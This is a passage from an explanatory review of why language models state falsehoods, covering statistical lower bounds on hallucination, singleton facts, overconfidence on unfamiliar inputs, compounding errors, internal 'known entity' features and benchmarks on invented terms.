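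Cut-offs aren't always sharp. Claude Sonnet 4 had an earlier, smaller drop in February 2023, possibly because its developers added less data from later dates. A model can also refuse to discuss events that were in its training data, so researchers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The natural experiment works well for unpredictable news but is less reliable for problems that a model can solve by reasoning. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics papers. Models relying on memory of the papers should have done worse on those published after their training cut-offs. Instead, accuracy across eight models was about 2 points higher on the later papers, perhaps because their results were easier.

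The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of papers in the same collection and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for the later papers. A similar test on an earlier collection of papers, with three other models, found drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points. By contrast, a drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, disappeared when another model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the original versions of problems published after their cut-offs.

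So a steady score across the cut-off doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues showed this with OLMo 2, an open model, using 40 papers that were definitely in its training data. They ranked 10,000 training documents by influence on each answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the multi-step questions. Some of this difference is expected, because the fill-in-the-blank questions repeat the paper's own sentences and influence scores respond strongly to shared wording. But it also fits the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found. A model often has to recall a missing word in an abstract, but it can sometimes work out a theorem's consequence using methods it learned elsewhere, whether or not it was trained on the paper.

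## Why does a model that fits its data well still state falsehoods?

A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" works well because people often type both. If the same model wrote whole posts about who ate what for lunch, almost all of them would be false, even if its word frequencies closely matched those of real posts. Kalai and Vempala (2024) use an example like this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to distinguish good prediction, which is all that next-token training rewards, from truthful writing. They prove that for some kinds of fact, a model that predicts well must produce false statements at a minimum rate, even when every training text is true. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". Their proof compares writing a text with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

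### From writing a text to judging one

Every plausible text is either valid or an error. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors. In a hypothetical test called "Is It Valid?", a classifier has to label texts as valid or not. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance.

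Any language model can serve as this classifier. If E is the number of possible errors, we label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The misclassification rate is the share of test texts that the classifier labels wrongly. V is the number of valid texts, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution.

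The classifier can wrongly accept an error. Each such error appears in the test with probability 1/(2E), but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice as often. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, so that they cause mistakes on 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also assigns 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most V/E of this, because each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest, nearly 30%, goes to errors.

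We can check the bound with a single birthday. Suppose the source of the training text sometimes gives Priya's birthday, but the training data leaves it out by chance, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong whenever the test presents the true date, which is half the time. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

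The proof covers any model that fits a distribution of texts, whether or not it writes one token at a time. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" could still continue with "actually, I have no idea". But as Kalai and Vempala note, training text rarely contains such retractions, so a model that fits the text will rarely write them.

### Why a good fit keeps the calibration term small

Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Multiply all their probabilities by the same factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. The loss becomes

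loss(s) = −0.7 ln s + ln(0.6s + 0.4) + a constant.

At s = 1 the slope of the loss is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so raising s a little lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 1.56, where the model gives these texts exactly 70%. In general, the size of the slope at s = 1 equals δ. If the model's weights can make roughly this adjustment, training reaches a minimum only when δ is close to zero.

This requirement is modest, since even a useless model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. Developers could estimate δ by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's outputs above it. The original proof by Kalai and Vempala requires fuller calibration, over pieces of information rather than strings of words, which they accept may be intractable to measure in many models. The GPT-4 results on calibration come from multiple-choice questions,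 so they support the assumption only indirectly.

### Facts that appear only once

In a corpus of 1,000 birthday statements, suppose 200 concern people whom the corpus mentions only once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. It estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source would concern someone the corpus doesn't mention. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

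We can see why the estimate works by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other 999 mention the same person. In exactly 200 cases they don't, so a removed statement concerns a new person 20% of the time. The next statement from the source should do so about as often. With 1,000 statements, the estimate is typically within about three percentage points of the truth.

Kalai and colleagues assume that each birthday is random and independent of the others, so the training data can't help the model guess the birthday of a person missing from it. Such a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If questions come from the same source as the statements, and the model gives a date as often as the source does, it should be wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of them.

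The formal theorem is more cautious. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, it states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The term with N allows for unlucky samples, and it is large for small corpora. Here is what the theorem guarantees when the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero:

| Training statements | Allowance for sampling | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
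|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

So for 1,000 statements, 20% is a sensible estimate but not a guarantee. A simple calibrated model can memorise every birthday in the data and guess at random for everyone else. This model errs at about the singleton rate, so no one could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

That model has memorised all 200 people whom the corpus mentions once. Their number indicates how many people the corpus leaves out, and the unavoidable errors are about the people left out. Real models often also get facts wrong about people who are rarely mentioned, as BLOOM did on trivia questions with few relevant documents, so their error rates can be well above the minimum. The 20% figure also weights people by how often the source mentions them. A test that weighted obscure and famous people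 equally would produce more errors.

Collecting more text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. The minutes of a local meeting may contain facts that appear on no other page, and developers also deliberately remove duplicates from training data.

The theorem does much less to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most papers and books are mentioned on many pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because their capacity is limited and they have to store so much else. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation in May 2025, each gave a different wrong answer.

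Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that run through all the valid texts, so a classifier can tell that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error without having seen it before. The misclassification rate is close to zero, and the bound no longer implies any errors. The same applies to a comparison such as 572 < 120,523, which follows from a rule even if nobody has written it down. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, and facts like birthdays arbitrary. The same training objective can therefore produce a model that spells new sentences correctly but invents birthdays.

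### Other reasons for errors

A model may fail to distinguish valid texts from errors even when a pattern exists. Trigram models, the tables of word counts that came before neural networks, use only the previous two words. Give one the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and it sees "out of" both times. Whatever probabilities it gives to "her mind" and "his mind", it has to use the same ones for both sentences, so its average error rate is one half. For questions with exactly one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that

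error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt,

where C is the smallest number of choices for any question, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of this type can reach. With two choices and an opt of one half, the minimum is one half. This bound has no calibration term, so being miscalibrated doesn't help.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to a poor model rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, was better at the task. It spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D.

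Some answers are too hard to compute. If a cipher is secure, nobody without the key can recover a message better than by chance, even though the encrypted text and the key together determine it. A model trained on correct decryptions would learn what messages look like but not which one is right. If the model is calibrated and its training data almost always gives an answer, it will almost always give one too, and nearly all of its answers will be wrong.

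The bound also assumes that users' prompts resemble the training text. Prompts often differ from it, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they do. In their example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may instead answer the more familiar question about feathers and lead. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a base model can reproduce. Kalai and colleagues leave these out of the theorem to show that errors would remain even if developers could remove every false sentence from the corpus.

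### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of training facts that appear only once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. When Miao and Kearns tried to fit an exact equation, its coefficients changed from one model and dataset to another.

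They then deliberately miscalibrated models by counting some training facts twice. This leaves the singleton rate of the original data unchanged but shifts the model's probability towards the repeated facts. Repeating just 312 facts, about 6% of a smaller corpus, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The benefit eventually disappeared as they repeated more facts. Repeating all of them had no effect, because doubling every count doesn't change the probabilities.

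The same idea had mixed results in transformers. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four models on 10,000 invented biographies. In a T5-Small experiment with a singleton rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training, and hallucination fell by about 40%. When prompted, the model recalled facts about as well as before, but its recall would have kept improving with ordinary training.

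GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came late. Early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8% to 10%, and repeating at both stages made little difference in any of the four models. The theorem doesn't explain why the timing matters. I would treat the 40% figure as evidence that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but I wouldn't rely on this method for large models.

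Repeating facts can also improve the score without teaching the model anything new, because a model that writes the repeated facts more often makes fewer false statements. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may start bringing up those facts unasked. They suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating facts at random, but they did not test this.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

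Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates, contrary to headlines that have presented hallucination as inevitable. The system answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the system doesn't match the training distribution. Suppose the source gives Priya's birthday 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound.

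Next-token training discourages a model from abstaining more often than people do in the training text, because that raises the loss. Post-training could encourage more abstention, although grading that rewards guessing discourages it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its prompt, because the model could check its answer against the document.

Abandoning calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that under similar assumptions, any model that makes statements beyond its training data will very probably make false ones. Suppose the birthdays of 10,000 people are missing from the data. Of the 3.65 million possible statements about them, 10,000 are true. If the data gives no reason to prefer one statement to another, each has a 1-in-365 chance of being true, whether the model spreads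 its probability over many of them or puts it all on one. Deliberate miscalibration therefore helps only if it keeps the model from making statements beyond its training data. This fits Miao and Kearns's explanation that repetition makes the model more likely to state facts it has already seen.

The argument depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but false for sums, spellings and most of the new combinations that models handle well. Many facts lie in between, such as the birthplace of someone with a Polish name. Kalai and Vempala say that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern, and that real data, with many facts in each document, might have a lower minimum rate of falsehoods than their idealised data.

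Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They define a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling. If γ is the average chance that the model's frontier statements are true, then

expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine. More singletons in the training data suggest that more remains unseen, so the model can make more discoveries and more hallucinations.

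To test this, they trained two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 12B, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, its properties and a description of its structure. The test used materials that entered a public database after the models' original training data ended. A singleton was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen together, that appeared only once in the new training data. Models trained on more singletons found more of the test materials, and the same happened in a second task on editing DNA. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of different element sets constant. When they tested GPT-OSS-20B on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

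Training for three or five passes over the data removed the effect. Miscalibration then rose with the share of singletons, which fits the theory. But the experiment matches the theory only loosely, because the theorem counts statements that appear once and the experiment counts sets of elements. The researchers also counted only exact formulas in the database as correct, so some of the outputs they counted as hallucinations may be real materials that nobody has recorded.

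### Inevitability by construction

A different kind of proof makes no assumption about what the training data contains. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every computable language model gives wrong answers to some questions. They use diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the questions, then choose the correct answers so that each model is wrong on the question with its own number:

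| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

If questions can have many possible answers, the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of models 1 to n. Each model is then wrong on the question with its own number and on every later one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which there is one set of correct answers for which every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

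A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still very rarely make an error in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model could be right on the first 29 questions and wrong on all the others, and its users would see an error about once in 537 million questions. Kalai and Vempala's bound is about how often errors occur, so where its assumptions hold, it matters more in practice than the number of questions a model gets wrong.

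The correct answers in the diagonal proof are also chosen specifically to differ from the models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that it presumes a true function defined outside the list of models. Nothing in the proof connects that function to birthdays, case law or medicine. The conclusion also depends on whether abstaining counts as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) treats a refusal as failure in its example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it isn't a falsehood. If "I don't know" is acceptable, this argument doesn't apply to the system with the database and calculator either.

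### Avoiding falsehood at the cost of breadth

Suppose a model has seen the numbers 4, 8, 12 and 20, and has to produce more from the same source without being told when it is wrong. The source might contain all multiples of 4 or all even numbers. Writing 16 and 24 is correct in both cases, but if the source contains all even numbers, a model that writes only multiples of 4 leaves out half of them. Writing 6 would cover more of the even numbers but would be an error if the source contains only multiples of 4.

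Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a general version of this problem in 2024. As Das and Srivastava summarise it, the learner sees only valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its errors. Work from 1967 had shown that the learner can't always identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it generates is valid, though it may make errors before that point.

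This is consistent with the proof that going beyond the data leads to hallucination, because the assumptions differ. Here, the possible languages restrict which unseen strings can be valid, so the examples carry information about new strings, just as a few slopes can be enough to learn the formula for all of them. Known birthdays carry no information about anyone else's, so the only safe course is to say nothing about the birthdays of people missing from the data.

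According to Kalai and colleagues, work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can therefore have a very low error rate because it has learned a great deal or because it produces only a narrow range of outputs, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

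Feedback can supply information that the training text lacks, such as the fact that a particular date is not Priya's birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Hanneke and colleagues in which the learner can ask a person or other judge whether a text is valid. The method minimises hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while the model still produces new statements.

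## Why are answers to unfamiliar questions so often confident?

The statistical lower bound explains why a model that fits its training text will sometimes be wrong, but not why its wrong answers read like right ones. The wrong answers sound right largely because the training text has far more examples of an answer's form than of the answer itself. A date nearly always follows "She was born on", and a model can learn this from millions of sentences about other people, even if the training text never gives the birthday of the woman in question.

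Suppose that after these words a model gives 98% of its probability to dates, spread evenly over the 365 days of the year. (For simplicity, this example assumes each date is a single token.) Each date gets about 0.27%. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, and the finished sentence might be "She was born on 9 May". A model that had learned the birthday and gave 98% to 9 May would write the same sentence.

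### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to the tokens it writes, which was 0.27% for the guessed date and 98% for the learned one. It can also mean the tone of the wording, which was identical in both cases, or a signal inside the network that differs between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, whether or not the wording reflects it.

A model's confidence in an answer often doesn't match the probability or the tone of the sentence it writes. A sentence can have a low probability even when the model puts all its probability on one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. If a model splits its probability evenly among them, each gets only a third, although no other city gets any. Tone is also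 a poor guide to the model's confidence, since a model may write "I'm fairly sure" only because those words are common in that kind of reply.

### What networks do far from their training data

The softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities, so a network's certainty about an unfamiliar input depends on the scores it gives that input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier becomes almost completely certain if the input is far enough from the training data.

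The proof concerns networks built from ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change at a constant rate. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. Suppose "cat" and "dog" start with equal scores, and "cat" pulls ahead by 0.5 for each unit of distance. The probability of "cat" is 73% after 2 units, 99.3% after 10 and 99.995% after 20.

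Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, whose response fades with distance from its training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far enough away. Growing certainty therefore depends on the architecture and not on the softmax alone.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It applies even less directly to language models, because a strange prompt is an unusual arrangement of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and most transformers also rescale their internal vectors to a standard size at each layer.

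With more realistic inputs, the opposite often happens. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 60% of the training pictures showed dogs, the network would drift towards a 60% probability of "dog" for any unfamiliar picture.

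The researchers traced this to the size of the network's internal vectors. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors that match the weights less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, and in trained networks these together approximate the optimal constant solution. The pattern held across eight datasets, one of them text, but failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks also begin training this way, learning the overall frequency of each answer before they use the input.

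This result applies to language models better than Hein's theorem does. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which the base model could not answer well. In one version, the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's predicted probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

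On open trivia questions, a model trained only on real answers defaulted to inventing them, although training it to abstain changed this default. A drift towards the average answer can therefore still produce confident prose, because the average answer to a question about a birthday is a date. Spreading the probability over hundreds of dates is suitably cautious, but the reader sees only the one date the model writes.

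Experiments with image generators suggest that a model can't reliably avoid confident answers to unfamiliar questions by answering only those to which it assigns a high probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits it needed to encode each value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits for new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. They found the same effect in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one piece at a time, much as a language model predicts text.

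*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect appears particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the photographs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect by the difference between the most probable data and typical data. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but nobody would expect to see it, because far more sequences have about 60 heads.

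These experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. But the coin example applies to any probability model, including one for text. A short, bland sentence about a person who doesn't exist can be more probable than a long, accurate one about a real person.

### How an early guess becomes evidence

Each token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. During pretraining, the context came from real documents, where a name or place near the start was usually a good clue to what followed, and the model treats its own guesses the same way. Suppose it has no information about where someone was born and writes "Lyon", which had a probability of 5%. "France" is now almost certain to come next, and a French school or a French-speaking family becomes more likely. If the sentence has nine other tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the average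 across all ten is 86%, which hides the low probability of the guess that the rest depends on. If the birthplace comes up again, the model can also copy "Lyon" from its own earlier text.

Models are trained on real text but in use must continue their own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that errors of this kind doom models that write one token at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises his argument with a calculation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.004%.

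The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also requires two assumptions. One is that the error rate stays above some fixed level at every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and only a few key tokens carry a serious risk of error. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% risk each and the rest have none, it is correct 82% of the time. The probability of a correct answer then falls more slowly with length, but it still falls exponentially if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length.

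The other assumption, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds into its analysis, is that later tokens can't undo an earlier error. But models often revise earlier steps while they write. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 1% at each step, and once off track, gets back on with probability 10% at each step. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, as the answer gets longer.

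Theory alone can't tell us which case applies. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) borrows bounds from research on machines that learn by imitation. With an average error of ε per step and T steps, the total lies between εT, if errors don't accumulate, and εT², in the worst case. For a 1% error and 100 steps, that is anywhere from 1 to 100. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a model in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely:

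failure probability at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t − 1).

Here q is the failure probability when everything so far is correct, and c is the influence of earlier errors. With q at 1% and c at 0.05, the failure probability is 2.5% at step 20 and 10.9% at step 50. The paper presents this as a rough intuition and doesn't fit either number to data.

Current models routinely write many coherent pages, which is evidence against LeCun's prediction. Compounding also isn't the only reason that long texts are hard. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that GPT-2 misestimated the probability of long sentences by more than its average error per token would predict.

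However, correction helps with some errors much more than others. A model can redo a sum it got wrong, and the new result may contradict the old one. But when a model invents a biography and gives the birthplace as "Lyon", it writes the rest to fit, so nothing in the biography contradicts the birthplace. To catch this kind of error, the model needs some sign that it never knew the birthplace.

### Recognising a name

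Language models do contain a signal of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal vectors into "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing.

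Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and others on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features worked for all four types of entity and were clearest in the middle layers.

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unknown entities and even refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, the model invented facts about a fictional player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name, which makes it harder for later layers to retrieve facts about the entity.

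Ferrando and colleagues found these features using autoencoders trained on the base model, which suggests that next-token training produces the signal and post-training then links it to refusals. Distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps a base model predict text, because it can predict specific facts about Michael Jordan but needs to spread its probability more widely for Wilson Brown.

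The signal doesn't reliably affect the wording of the answer. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still leaned towards "yes". In an earlier Gemma chat model, they also found a separate feature that tracked uncertainty just before an answer. This feature was useful but far from dependable as a warning. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, it could be used to identify which was correct about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

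Anthropic's researchers studied how such signals interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in 2025 in the company's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Without the usual chat formatting, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it had no record of him. The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in chats. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so the model can answer.

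This mechanism can misfire because recognising someone's name is different from knowing a particular fact about them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers substantially reduced the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without this change.

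So a model may be most likely to invent facts about people it knows moderately well. But the evidence for the whole mechanism is incomplete. The researchers needed very strong interventions to change the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. They also chose examples where their method had worked.

Another post in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature for a question it could normally answer. A feature like this may therefore reflect what the character would say as well as what the model can recall.

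### Confidence over many answers

Another way to look for a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is correct on about 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence.

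More than 650 experiments tested models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest ones. Larger models got more answers right, but their calibration was no better.

Next-token training doesn't directly optimise for this, because its loss treats every wording as a different string. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with an argument like the earlier one about rescaling probabilities. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If it lowered the probability of every wording of that answer until the total was 60%, its average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict at the start of its answer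 how likely the answer is to have each meaning.

The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they only conjecture that training finds these improvements. To test the conjecture, they trained small add-ons for five base models to predict each model's own mix of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

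The explanation correctly predicts where calibration fails. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they could not predict their final answers in advance and became underconfident. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but too many samples gave a different one. Post-trained models were often overconfident, which is unsurprising if their later training used a different objective.

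Semantic entropy is a closely related measure. It summarises how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × log p(meaning).

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question vary in meaning. If ten answers all mean Paris, it is zero, however the model phrases them. If they split six, three and one over three cities, it is 0.90, and if they give ten different dates, it is 2.30. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. It works best on arbitrary guesses, because a model guessing a birthday will usually give a different date each time. It can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

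### Confident errors on facts the model can recall

Some consistent errors come from false or incomplete information in the training data. Others occur even though the model can recall the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for the second kind in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They kept only trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put a short introduction before each question. One was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other described two students taking a difficult test.

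The models then got some of these questions wrong. For each model, the researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above this threshold, and the share varied somewhat depending on whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. The post-trained version of Mistral was worse than the base version. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of the post-trained model's errors had one of at least 90%.

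A model can be well calibrated even if a large share of its errors are confident. If a calibrated model answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and 20 with 30% confidence, it will get 8 of the first group wrong and 14 of the second, so 36% of its errors will be confident. The pattern in Llama's confident errors is more telling, because they were not random. When Llama made a confident error on a trivia question after one introduction, it was much more likely to make one after the other introduction too. By one measure, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

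The story about the students also makes the result harder to interpret. In it, Alice is the smarter of the two, Bob only needs to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Bob then answers the questions, so a model that predicts a wrong answer may be making a good prediction about Bob. The child's request doesn't have this problem, but a model could still give the kind of answer it associates with the setting. This fits the experiment in which playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" feature. *HACK* (2025) continues this work by sorting hallucinations by whether the model has the right knowledge and how certain it is, since remedies that rely on uncertainty will miss the confident ones.

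### Questions about things that don't exist

It is hard to know what a model had a chance to learn about a real but obscure subject. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoid this problem by asking about 62,411 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones to make phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", then discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. A model passes if it declines to answer or says that it can't find the subject, and any other answer counts as a hallucination.

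Across six widely used open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question was whether something existed, but 33.4% when the question was what it meant. Here are results for the invented terms on a smaller set of questions, including some newer models:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
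| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

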